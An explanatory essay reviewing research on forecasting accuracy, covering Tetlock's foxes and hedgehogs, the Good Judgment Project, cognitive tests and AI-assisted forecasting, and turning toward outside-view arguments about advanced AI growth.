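Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, so their advantage was more than a matter of caution.

Overcoming Bias lists the groups' and formulas' scores on one of the book's accuracy measures. Higher is better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of the particular case | 0.035 |
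| Aggressive extrapolation of the particular case | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Base rates of the forecast period itself | 0 |
| Chance (the chimp) | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, restrictive version | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, expansive version | −0.045 |

The gaps look small because the scale is compressed. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. The lag models explained 47% on average. Muehlhauser quotes Tetlock's guide to calibration scores, in which 0.01 means that stated probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average, and 0.04 means about 20 points.

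Experience-led reasoning did both very well and very badly in this table. Formulas that extended each case's recent trend beat every group of experts. Formulas that matched their probabilities to recent frequencies did no better than hedgehogs, and one did worse. The base rates of the forecast period itself, which nobody could have known in advance, did as well as the average expert, so frequencies seem to have shifted between the years before the forecasts and the years they covered. These results make it hard to cite Tetlock in support of using base rates for AI, since the formulas that did well in his study followed trends.

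Surprisingly, specialists did about as well as dilettantes, though they beat the undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful". The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) thinks this result should have been expected. He argues that experts accumulate facts about a subject, but their training doesn't include a reliable way of turning those facts into predictions.

### How expecting change hurt the scores

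Forecasters of all kinds overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than dilettantes. Hedgehogs also overpredicted change more than foxes did. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that this was why hedgehogs performed worse.

An invented example shows how much the habit can reduce accuracy. A hedgehog uses her theory to predict the direction of change in each of a hundred countries. On every question she gives 30% to no change, 60% to the change her theory predicts and 10% to the opposite change. Suppose nothing changes in 50 countries, the predicted change comes in 30 and the opposite change in 20. When change comes, her theory is right about the direction more often than not, but her Brier score is 0.253, worse than the chimp's 0.222.

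If she kept her theory and her six-to-one confidence about direction, but cut the total probability of change from 70% to the correct 50%, she would say 50%, 43% and 7%. She would then score 0.218, slightly better than the chimp. In this example, expecting too much change is enough to turn a somewhat useful theory into forecasts worse than random ones.

The gap between the styles was widest when hedgehogs forecast several years ahead in their own speciality. LeCompte gives two possible reasons. Hedgehogs may become less accurate the further ahead they project a rigid view, and knowing more may make them less flexible. The second reason would fit the finding that subject knowledge helped only the foxes.

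Arithmetic may explain part of the effect of distance. If the chance of an event is f in each year, and the years are independent, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

a formula that Tetlock and colleagues use as the standard for coherent long-range forecasts. Suppose the true chance of a coup is 4% a year and an expert believes it is 10%. She is 6 percentage points too high for the first year. Over five years she should say 41% when the right answer is 18%, so she is about 22 points too high, and the resulting calibration error is about 14 times as large. An expert who is equally wrong about every year will look much worse on long-term questions, even if her thinking about distant years is no more rigid than her thinking about next year.

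Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts also have a career incentive to exaggerate whatever makes their speciality important, so people who study nuclear proliferation would tend to see a high risk of it. This could help explain why specialists in general overpredicted change, but since foxes had the same incentive, it can't explain why only the hedgehogs among them lost accuracy in their own fields.

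### Why failed forecasts changed so few minds

Hedgehogs stayed overconfident partly because they ignored the chance that their theory was wrong. When Tetlock broke down his experts' forecasts, he found that almost all of the experts had estimated the probability of an event assuming their worldview was right, then reported it as the event's overall probability. Foxes did this too, but they were more likely to have weighed conflicting considerations first. A hedgehog who trusts her theory doesn't make that correction, and each step she adds to her argument feels to her like further support.

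Tetlock also tested whether experts changed their minds when events went against them. He compared how much they revised their beliefs with the revision required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs made 19% of the required revision and foxes made 59%. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% and foxes made 60%.

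The difference between 19% and 80% matters more than either number alone. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her theory. An event has an 80% chance if the theory is right and a 30% chance if a rival theory is right. The event doesn't happen, so by Bayes' theorem her confidence should fall to 53%. Next year a similar event does happen, which should bring her back up to 75%, a little below where she started.

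A hedgehog who moves 19% of the way after the failure drops only to 75%. She then moves 80% of the way after the success and ends at 86%, more confident than when she started, even though her theory has been wrong as often as right. A fox who moves 59% and then 60% of the way ends at 75%, the figure the theorem gives, because he under-adjusts about equally after failure and success. If the hedgehog kept updating this way over a long enough mixed record, she would become nearly certain of her theory. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs even became more confident immediately after being wrong.

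Experts had seven ways of protecting a theory from a failed forecast, which Tetlock called belief-system defences. They said that:

- the conditions for a fair test had never been met
- a shock from outside had intervened
- the predicted event had almost happened
- it would still happen, only later
- politics is too unpredictable for anyone to be blamed
- theirs was the right mistake to make, given what was at stake
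- they had been unlucky

Any of these defences can be true. Wars are sometimes narrowly avoided, and forecasts made with 90% confidence should fail one time in ten. The defences are suspicious because experts used them selectively. Collins notes that forecasters often excused their own near misses, but almost none excused a rival's.

Tetlock examined the "almost" defence in a 1998 paper, *Close Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses*. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly took another course. In one study, specialists in world politics tended to reject close-call claims that undermined their preferred explanation of past events. In another, experts whose forecasts had failed readily accepted that the outcome they predicted had nearly happened. Both tendencies were stronger among experts with a strong preference for simplicity and settled answers.

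In 2001 Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow published experiments on historical reasoning. Experts who believed in general laws of politics and wanted firm explanations again resisted the idea that well-explained events could easily have gone differently. But when experts were asked to imagine in detail other ways an event such as the Cuban missile crisis could have ended, those alternatives came to seem more likely to them. The exercise also made their probabilities incoherent, and Tetlock found the same problem when he asked experts to imagine the future.

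### The scenario experiment

Companies and governments often ask planners to write several detailed stories about the future, hoping this will open their minds. Chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* tests the practice. In one exercise, experts judged whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to 100%. They then judged more detailed futures that combined election results, the referendum vote, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness between the two sides.

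The detailed futures were alternatives to one another, so their probabilities should also have added up to 100%. They added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for foxes.

Gardner and Tetlock describe the underlying error in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). A dam collapse in California that drowns many people can't be more likely than many people drowning in California for any reason, because the collapse is only one way that could happen. But people often think it is more likely, because the dam makes the drowning easier to picture. A forecaster who pictures ten paths to a change one after another will give each one slightly too much probability, and the excess adds up.

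Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't undo the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert begins with a 70% chance that Quebec stays in Canada and a 30% chance that it leaves. After reading the detailed futures, she assigns a total of 80% to those in which it stays and 80% to those in which it leaves. Rescaling gives each outcome 50%, so her estimate of the chance of a break-up has risen by 20 percentage points, although she has learned nothing about Quebec. LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more when it described change than when it described the status quo, so the exercise would tend to worsen the experts' most common error.

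The scenarios hurt foxes' accuracy more than hedgehogs'. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores stayed about the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously, and after rescaling, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte calls the evidence of lost accuracy limited, but it does come from an experiment, unlike Tetlock's main comparison of foxes and hedgehogs. The experiment also revealed a weakness in the foxes' style, which otherwise did better. A fox who reads a vivid account of the near future, such as the scenario of rapid AI progress in *AI 2027*, may be more likely to overrate it than a hedgehog whose theory rules it out.

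### The hedgehogs' defence

The most appealing argument for hedgehogs is that they predict big surprises. They use probabilities of 0% and 100% more often than foxes do, and when something dramatic happens, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. Gardner and Tetlock accept this, but add that hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms, and that whether the correct predictions justify the false alarms is a value judgement.

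Tetlock changed the scoring to give hedgehogs extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but found that no reasonable bonus made up for the bold forecasts that failed. LeCompte adds that hedgehogs' boldest forecasts were wrong more often than right.

The argument is also flawed because people who fear missing a disaster don't need inflated probabilities. If failing to prepare for a coup would be nine times as bad for an embassy as preparing unnecessarily, the embassy should prepare whenever the chance of a coup is above 10%. A fox's honest estimate of 15% is therefore enough to justify preparing. A forecaster who raises that estimate to 60% to be on the safe side makes the embassy's decision for it, and misleads everyone else for whom the relative harm of the two mistakes is different.

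Hedgehogs might have scored worse because they faced harder questions, for example by specialising in more turbulent countries. Tetlock adjusted the scores for difficulty, but this helped both groups and the gap remained. He also adjusted for disputes about what had happened, but foxes and hedgehogs raised these about equally often, so this didn't close the gap either.

Giving partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses. A large enough allowance would make the two groups' scores equal, but it would have to be implausibly large, and it would mean accepting the "almost right" defence from people who did not accept it from their rivals.

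Some hedgehogs objected that five years was too short. They argued that single events may be unpredictable, but the long-run direction of the world is clear. Tetlock replied that hedgehogs disagreed about that direction. His sample included believers in several incompatible ideologies, and at most a few of them could be right. This reply supports the finding about hedgehogs as a group, but a particular hedgehog could still have the right theory and be proved right after the study ends. Many people with strong theories about AI believe this about themselves.

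Cochrane, the economist whose defence of hedgehogs appeared earlier, also thought Tetlock had asked for the wrong kind of forecast. He argued that hedgehogs understand causes, so they should be good at predicting what will happen if a government adopts a policy, even if they can't predict whether the government will adopt it. Gardner and Tetlock called this worth testing but very hard to test. Governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can always say that the condition was not met. They also doubted that conditional forecasts would vindicate the hedgehogs, because they knew of almost no evidence that experts are worse at predicting policies than at predicting results. If experts are no worse at predicting policies, letting them take the policy as given would not remove an unusual amount of error.

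Collins reports a better argument for hedgehogs, which is that the average of all their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Averaging helped the hedgehogs more because their extreme forecasts in opposite directions cancelled out.

Averaging can't remove errors that forecasters share, however. If the hedgehog who said 30%, 60% and 10% is averaged with an opponent who said 30%, 10% and 60%, the result is 30%, 35% and 35%. That scores 0.228, which is better than either forecaster alone but slightly worse than the chimp, because both gave too little probability to the status quo. Since the real hedgehog and fox averages were nearly equal in accuracy, much of the hedgehogs' disadvantage must have come from errors that differed from one hedgehog to the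 next. Foxes also overpredicted change, though less than hedgehogs did, so their average would have contained some of the same error.

Tschoegl and Armstrong build a defence of hedgehogs on this finding. Tschoegl had spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's clients, and he noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. The review's rule of thumb, based on their habits, is to talk to four foxes, an optimistic hedgehog and a pessimistic hedgehog, then use the average and spread of all six forecasts. On this view, a hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus becomes useless. This is a good reason to listen to hedgehogs without necessarily believing any one of them, but the method works only if the pool contains both optimistic and pessimistic hedgehogs.

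Bueno de Mesquita proposed another way of combining the styles, which applies theory-led reasoning to experience-led inputs. He collects facts from area specialists, who he thinks are more likely to be foxes, and uses them in a game theory model to deduce what each group of decision makers will do. Gardner and Tetlock wanted to see the model's forecasts compared with the average forecast of the same specialists. They point out that beating most of the specialists individually would prove little, since a simple average often beats 80% or more of the people whose forecasts went into it.

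### Was the test unfair to experts?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it made experts look worse than they are. In a post on Econlib (2005), he pointed to Tetlock's rule of not asking the experts "dumb" questions too often. Experts find a question dumb when they all know the answer, so Caplan argued that Tetlock had removed the questions on which experts agree and are probably right, and then found that they did badly on the rest. In his view, the study shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions but provides no evidence against their core findings.

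Caplan later wrote in another Econlib post (2007) that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Collins explains that they were too easy for chimps because the list of answers contained only sensible options. Nobody could lose points by predicting that an economy would grow by a million percent next year. An ignorant forecaster asked to name a growth rate without a list might do far worse than one who assigned a one-third probability to each of three reasonable ranges. The undergraduates did badly even with the list, which supports Caplan's claim.

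His criticism is valid against the popular summary that experts know no more than a chimp. Tetlock and colleagues also reject that summary and say that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock said that using the book as a reason to ignore experts on the consequences of Brexit was a somewhat dangerous misreading.

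But the criticism weakens the other comparisons much less. The extrapolation formulas were more accurate than the experts on the same hard questions. Foxes and hedgehogs answered the same kinds of question, and Tetlock had adjusted for difficulty. Caplan's point would help the hedgehogs' case only if they did especially well on the easy questions that Tetlock left out. That is possible, since a good theory may be most useful where its field has reached agreement, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence for it. In any case, experts have reached a consensus on few of the disputed questions about advanced AI.

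### Style as a cause of accuracy

Tetlock's main result is a correlation, because he didn't assign experts to think like foxes or hedgehogs. Foxes may have been more accurate because they were better with numbers or spent longer on each question. Education, experience and access to secret information made no significant difference to accuracy, which rules out some obvious alternative explanations, but he couldn't measure everything. Muehlhauser notes more generally that, without a randomised trial, it is hard to learn which factors made some forecasters more accurate. The fox–hedgehog scale also failed to predict accuracy in a later forecasting tournament, which is another reason to doubt that it captures a stable cause.

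Collins notes that the experts were filling in a survey with no serious stakes, and that many of their answers were probably off the top of their heads. An economist who had a model of a country's growth may not have run it. The study may therefore have measured hedgehogs' quick guesses, which could be worse than the forecasts they make when they work through their theory. That would matter for AI, where some theory-led forecasters have spent months on a single model. But foxes were in the same hurry, and hedgehogs' weakest forecasts came from specialists answering in their own fields, who should have had the most prepared thoughts to draw on.

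The results also come mostly from forecasts of one to five years. The 2024 follow-up by Tetlock and colleagues covered longer periods, using forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. They chose these subjects because change is rare but does happen, in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. So expertise can help with distant forecasts in some fields, which the original book had no data to show.

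The follow-up could not test whether hedgehogs do better when their predictions get the decades they asked for, because Tetlock had not collected the full set of style measures alongside the long-range questions. He had treated those questions as a sideline, with small samples and little time for the experts to think. The 1997 forecasters answered only two opinion scales, on whether nuclear deterrence is fragile and on whether world politics was leaving the old rules of power behind. Those scales measured which theories the forecasters held, but not how firmly they reasoned from them.

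## Forecasting experiments and psychological tests

In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran a large experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to training courses or teams. They could not randomly assign thinking styles, such as being a hedgehog, but they tested for them, along with the volunteers' abilities, before each season. Thinking style predicted accuracy only weakly, and much less well than how people worked during the tournament.

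### A tournament with random assignment

The Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups submitted daily probabilities on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after two years because the project was so far ahead.

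In the first year the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine conditions. Some volunteers took a short course in probabilistic reasoning, some took a course in building scenarios, and some had no training. Within each group, some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some worked in online teams of about 15. In the second year the researchers kept only the probabilistic course and the teams, and compared them with no training and working alone.

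Mellers and colleagues analysed the 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Together they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. Their average Brier score, halved to fit a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.15, compared with 0.265 for someone who gives every answer the same probability.

Some people consistently forecast better than others. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. The gap would not have lasted if luck had determined the rankings, so differences in thinking style could help explain it.

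### Thinking style and accuracy

Mellers and colleagues measured thinking style in three ways. A seven-item questionnaire measured actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. An eleven-item scale measured need for closure, the wish to reach a conclusion quickly and avoid ambiguity. Participants also read a short description of foxes and hedgehogs and rated which they resembled more when making predictions.

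The table gives correlations with Brier scores, which the researchers adjusted for question difficulty. A negative correlation means that people with more of the quality were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Pattern reasoning (Raven's matrices) | −0.23 |
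| Political knowledge, second-year test | −0.20 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Rating oneself as a hedgehog | 0.09 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |

Based on squared correlations, actively open-minded thinking accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy, and pattern reasoning for about 5%. In one analysis that also included ability, political knowledge, training and teamwork, open-mindedness no longer made a significant difference, but in another it still made a small one.

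Mellers and colleagues report that open-mindedness was the only one of the three style measures significantly related to accuracy. But the hedgehog correlation is almost the same size and in the direction Tetlock's study would suggest, with self-described hedgehogs slightly less accurate. Among 743 people, a correlation of 0.09 would normally be significant at the 5% level. It seems fairer to describe both associations as weak than to say that only one existed.

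It is also unclear what the fox–hedgehog scores measure. The paper describes a single question with a scale from 1 (very much more fox-like) to 5 (very much more hedgehog-like), but its results table lists scores from 1.9 to 6, and one five-point question with whole-number answers could produce neither of those. The scores look more like averages over several questions, perhaps on a longer scale. This discrepancy casts doubt on the paper's remark that the average participant, at 3.82, leaned slightly towards the hedgehog.

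### Why style mattered less than it had for experts

A crude measure could hide a real effect. If two qualities have a true correlation of r, and the tests used to measure them have reliabilities a and b (where 1 means no random error), the correlation that researchers should expect to see is

r × √(a × b)

The Brier scores had a reliability of 0.88 and the pattern-reasoning test had 0.71, so correcting their observed correlation of 0.23 for random measurement error gives a true correlation of about 0.29. Mellers and colleagues give no reliability for the fox–hedgehog rating. If it was 0.4, the true correlation between style and Brier scores would be about 0.15. The rating's reliability would have to be as low as 0.11 for style to correlate with Brier scores as strongly as pattern reasoning does. So random error alone is unlikely to have hidden a large effect, but people may misjudge their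 own style in systematic ways, which this correction doesn't account for.

The participants also differed from Tetlock's experts. They had volunteered to have their predictions scored for months, and they averaged 5.9 out of 7 on actively open-minded thinking. The sample included few closed-minded people, which made it hard to detect a link between open-mindedness and accuracy. Most participants were also not forecasting in a professional speciality, and Tetlock's hedgehogs did worst in their own specialities.

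The hedgehogs' other weakness was long-range forecasting, but the tournament's questions stayed open for only 109 days on average, and a wrong theory causes much smaller errors on short questions. The expert in the earlier example, who overestimated the yearly risk of a coup, was about 22 percentage points too high over five years. Over 109 days, the same belief makes her forecast only 2 points too high.

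Feedback may also have helped. Participants saw their Brier scores whenever a question closed, and leaderboards showed the top performers. Moore and colleagues point out that Tetlock's earlier experts had no timely feedback, no rewards for accuracy, and no practice or training in using probabilities. A hedgehog who sees her score every few weeks may find it harder to explain away her failed predictions.

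Moore and colleagues found little overconfidence under these conditions. Across 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, with most of the excess in the most confident forecasts. As information came in, people became more confident and more accurate at about the same rate. But in a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, which the paper cites, psychologists who read more and more about a patient's life grew surer of their diagnoses without getting better at them.

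People who forecast when advanced AI will arrive are closer to Tetlock's experts than to these volunteers, because many are specialists predicting their own field years ahead with little feedback. The tournament's weak correlations are therefore poor evidence that reasoning style doesn't matter for predicting AI timelines.

### A test of "inductive reasoning"

Mellers and colleagues conclude that the best forecasters were better at "inductive reasoning", which they measured with Raven's matrices. In this test, people see a grid of shapes with one piece missing and choose the piece that completes the pattern. The score measures how well they can find a rule in a set of diagrams, not whether they would consult past cases before making a forecast, so the finding doesn't show that experience-led forecasting works better.

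The paper describes inductive reasoning as the ability to connect a current problem, such as whether an African leader will fall from power, with possible historical analogies. This description can cause confusion because it is close to experience-led reasoning, but the matrices test contains no history. A physicist who derives everything from first principles might get a perfect score. In the tournament data, scores on the test had almost no relation to whether people called themselves foxes or hedgehogs (0.05).

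The advantage of pattern reasoning also seemed to shrink with practice. The correlation between pattern reasoning and Brier score was −0.22 on the first 50 questions and −0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would weaken if practice makes up for differences in ability.

### What an hour of training changed

The training experiment provides the project's best causal evidence, because forecasters were randomly assigned to take the course. The course, which took no more than an hour, taught forecasters to consider how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible and watch for common biases. Over the four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those of untrained forecasters. Moore and colleagues found that an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following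 year, and that training and teamwork together cut it to about 1%.

Some of the improvement may have come from extra effort. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that trained forecasters made more predictions per question than the control group, but concludes that the course also improved accuracy directly.

It is harder to say which part of the course helped. In the first year, the scenario course asked people to identify the main causes, question their assumptions, and imagine the best and worst cases. These methods are closer to the inside view than to counting past cases, yet the course improved Brier scores by 11%, about as much as the probabilistic course. The scenario course also warned against overconfidence and taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, which could have prevented the inflated totals in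 Tetlock's Canada exercise. Both courses might have worked by making people more careful with probabilities.

In the fourth year, to find out which parts of the training helped, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten taught principles they had used in each written explanation. Only one, "comparison classes" (the course's name for reference classes), was significantly associated with greater accuracy. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the AI Impacts summary that accompanies Kokotajlo's post, reports an average score of 0.17 for forecasts with that label and 0.26 for the next-best label. Principles about politics, such as knowing who holds power and what they want, showed no clear benefit.

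An obvious objection is that forecasters use reference classes on questions that have good ones, and those questions may be easier. Elections and interest-rate decisions have long records, while a new kind of diplomatic crisis doesn't. The researchers partly dealt with this by standardising the scores within each question, so that nobody got credit merely for choosing an easy one. (The 0.17 and 0.26 are standardised scores, so they are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores.)

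Even after standardising, the result is still observational. Good forecasters may have ticked "comparison classes" more often, and people may have ticked it only when they found a class that fitted well. Forecasters used the method in only 580 of about 6,700 explanations. If it helps only on questions with a good reference class, the average benefit on those questions is a poor guide to what would happen if people had to use it on the rest.

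Two other labels show that these associations can be misleading. Explanations that mentioned a post-mortem of past errors went with worse forecasts, probably because people conduct post-mortems after making mistakes. Explanations that drew on "other perspectives" also went with worse forecasts, but people may look for other opinions mostly when they are stuck, so that result may not count against the practice, which is one of the fox's main habits.

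Kokotajlo thinks the project's data and the success of simple formulas in Tetlock's earlier study are strong evidence for the outside view. He also notes that Tetlock recommends starting with the outside view and then adjusting with the inside view. About half of the project's forecasters had learned to use reference classes, and presumably some relied on them heavily, yet the project's combined forecasts did at least as well as its best individuals. Kokotajlo infers that using the outside view as often as possible would not have beaten the combined forecasts. Tetlock also sees a role for hedgehogs, because foxes can evaluate and combine their detailed causal models.

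The project's researchers also pushed the average forecast towards 0% or 100%, because if ten people have different evidence and each says 70%, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%. AI Impacts reports that this practice is still controversial, and that one expert thought its success in the tournament was a fluke.

### Returning to the question

The number of forecasts people made per question predicted accuracy better than any other variable in the table. The average was only 1.58, so a typical forecaster often gave one answer and never changed it.

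Frequent updaters were more accurate because they revised their forecasts as the situation changed, not because their first forecasts were better. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, and it grew when they scored only the last.

When a question has a deadline, forecasters should update even if there is no news. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a government will fall within 100 days, with the risk spread evenly over the period. After 50 days without news, she should say 16%, and after 90 she should say 3.5%. If the government survives, her average Brier score is 0.033 if she revised her forecast every day and 0.09 if she left it at 30%. Her first forecast may have been sensible, but because she didn't revise it, she ended up overpredicting change.

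AI Impacts, drawing on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports that superforecasters seem to make many small updates and an occasional big one. Bayes' theorem implies much the same pattern, since most news is weak evidence and a few events are strong evidence. Tetlock also claims that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and for a definition of this commitment, but found neither.

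In the tournament, calling oneself a hedgehog had almost no correlation with the number of forecasts made per question (−0.02), although Tetlock's foxes had earlier revised their beliefs more than his hedgehogs after a failed forecast. The number of forecasts doesn't measure the size of revisions, so hedgehogs in the tournament may still have revised less than the evidence required. But people who want to identify good forecasters would learn more from watching whether they return to a question than from asking whether they are foxes or hedgehogs.

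Teams may have encouraged the same habits. Team membership was assigned at random, so the benefit of teamwork is also causal. Team members spent longer on questions, updated somewhat more often, shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning. A forecaster who would never look for objections to her own theory could still hear them from her teammates.

### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasters' written explanations provide evidence of their reasoning style without relying on self-description. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, collected explanations from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They ranked 2,284 users by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and used software to compare the writing of the top 500 and bottom 500.

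The better forecasters wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks against 47 for the less accurate group. They made more uncertain statements, quoted outside sources more often and used less emotional language. Phrases typical of them included "it seems unlikely", "according to" and sentences beginning with "however", while the less accurate group favoured "it will be" and "will continue to". The better forecasters' use of "however" also fits Gardner and Tetlock's description of foxes.

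Accurate forecasters also used more words about the past, such as "ago", and fewer about the present and future, such as "now" and "soon". Zong and colleagues suggest that past events provide more reliable evidence about what will happen. This finding bears most directly on experience-led reasoning, but the difference in words about the past did not pass the stricter threshold the researchers set to guard against lucky results across 30 tests. The difference in words about the present and future did.

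Counting words can't show how someone reached a forecast. For example, "The president talked to the generals two days ago" is about the past but gives no base rate. Uncertain language may also just accompany moderate probabilities, which score better than extreme ones when people don't know much. Still, the explanations do contain information about skill, since a program using only the explanations could tell top-500 from bottom-500 forecasters about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

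### Newer cognitive tests

Tests of ability have become much better at predicting forecasting skill. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave a battery of tests to 170 people and later to 1,194 others. Each person also forecast quantities that change over time. Overall test performance correlated at about −0.7 with forecasting error in both groups, far stronger than any correlation in Mellers and colleagues' data.

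The full battery took about 103 minutes. The researchers cut this to 17 minutes by choosing the tests that gave the most information per minute, and still got a correlation of −0.61 in the first group. Raven's matrices were among the most informative tests but took 11 minutes. Shorter tests gave more information per minute, including one for denominator neglect, the tendency to focus on how many winning tickets a lottery has and overlook the total number of tickets.

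These results don't mean that ability accounts for most of the difference between forecasters in every setting. Some of the tests, such as continuing a series of numbers, resemble the forecasting questions. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were already well above average, and they could make up for lower ability by reading the news and revising their forecasts for months.

Merkle and colleagues' battery tested reasoning and numeracy but included no questionnaire on thinking style, so it can't show whether foxes and hedgehogs of equal ability differ in accuracy. It suggests that future studies of style need to measure ability well. Otherwise, an apparent advantage for experience-led forecasters might only reflect a preference for base rates among people who are good with numbers.

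### Forecasting with AI tools

People increasingly forecast with help from language models, which can look for base rates or objections on request. This might make a person's own reasoning style less important, but there is little evidence yet. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot study with 78 people in teams of three. Some teams worked unaided, and each of the others used one of four AI models. Each team discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and each member then gave an individual forecast.

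Among people who forecast without AI, those with higher general ability or more intellectual humility, a trait close to open-mindedness, tended to be more accurate. The correlation with forecasting error was about −0.45 for ability and −0.66 for humility. Among people who forecast with AI, ability no longer predicted accuracy (−0.10). Perspective-taking, the habit of considering other people's points of view, still did (−0.32), while the correlation for humility weakened to −0.25 and was not significant.

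Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had used the model. The 24 who mostly adopted its answer scored 0.104 on average, better than the 0.147 of people without AI but worse than the models alone, which averaged 0.055. Nine people used the model to check a guess they had already made, and scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% to everything. Another nine went back and forth with the model, questioning its reasoning and their own. They scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035.

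The nine people who checked a prior guess behaved rather like Tetlock's hedgehogs, who took new information as support for what they already believed. But Ming sorted people into groups after the fact, so the study can't show that their way of working caused their scores. The two groups were also very small, with nine people in each.

The data also have odd features. Ming excluded one participant's negative Brier score, which is impossible because squared errors can't be negative. The other scores look too similar. Someone who says 80% on ten separate questions, and has an 80% chance of being right on each, should expect a score of 0.16, but luck alone would typically move it by about 0.08 in either direction. The confidence interval for Ming's unaided group implies that individual scores typically varied by only about 0.009. Ming acknowledges the low variation and calls the findings preliminary.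 A larger replication in preparation is meant to assign people to different ways of working with the AI where feasible.

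## Arguments over whether past experience applies to advanced AI

Forecasters have no past cases of machines taking over most mental work, so they disagree about whether lessons from elections, wars and building projects apply to advanced AI. When Kokotajlo drew lessons from the Good Judgment Project in 2019, he acknowledged that its questions were mostly about politics and looked at most a few years ahead. He still advised AI forecasters to use the outside view far more than comes naturally, because people who were accurate on some political questions tended to be accurate on quite different ones. In 2021, more than a decade after the argument about AI and the outside view began, he asked them to stop using the term.

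### Hanson's growth eras

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is their word for such a sudden rise). Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded system would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

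Hanson had explained his method that June in *Outside View of Singularity* on Overcoming Bias. Nearly everyone who wrote about such a transition imagined in detail how it might happen, and he wanted to see how far he could get with the outside view instead. For past cases, he used the rare occasions when growth had jumped to a much faster rate. The table gives his figures as Yudkowsky later listed them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), and the last column shows the previous era's doubling time divided by the current era's.

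| Era | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148-fold |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267-fold |
| Industry | 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | 57-fold |

In an article that Econlib (2008) quotes, Hanson used experience-led reasoning to reach a startling forecast. He wrote that if the next jump in growth resembled the last two, growth would speed up between 60- and 250-fold, and the world economy would double every week to every month. His range is on the fast side, since dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 gives about three months and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year.

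He had little evidence for it. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he called the relevance of the eras before human hunters "very speculative". Without those eras, he had two jumps, and one was more than four times as large as the other.

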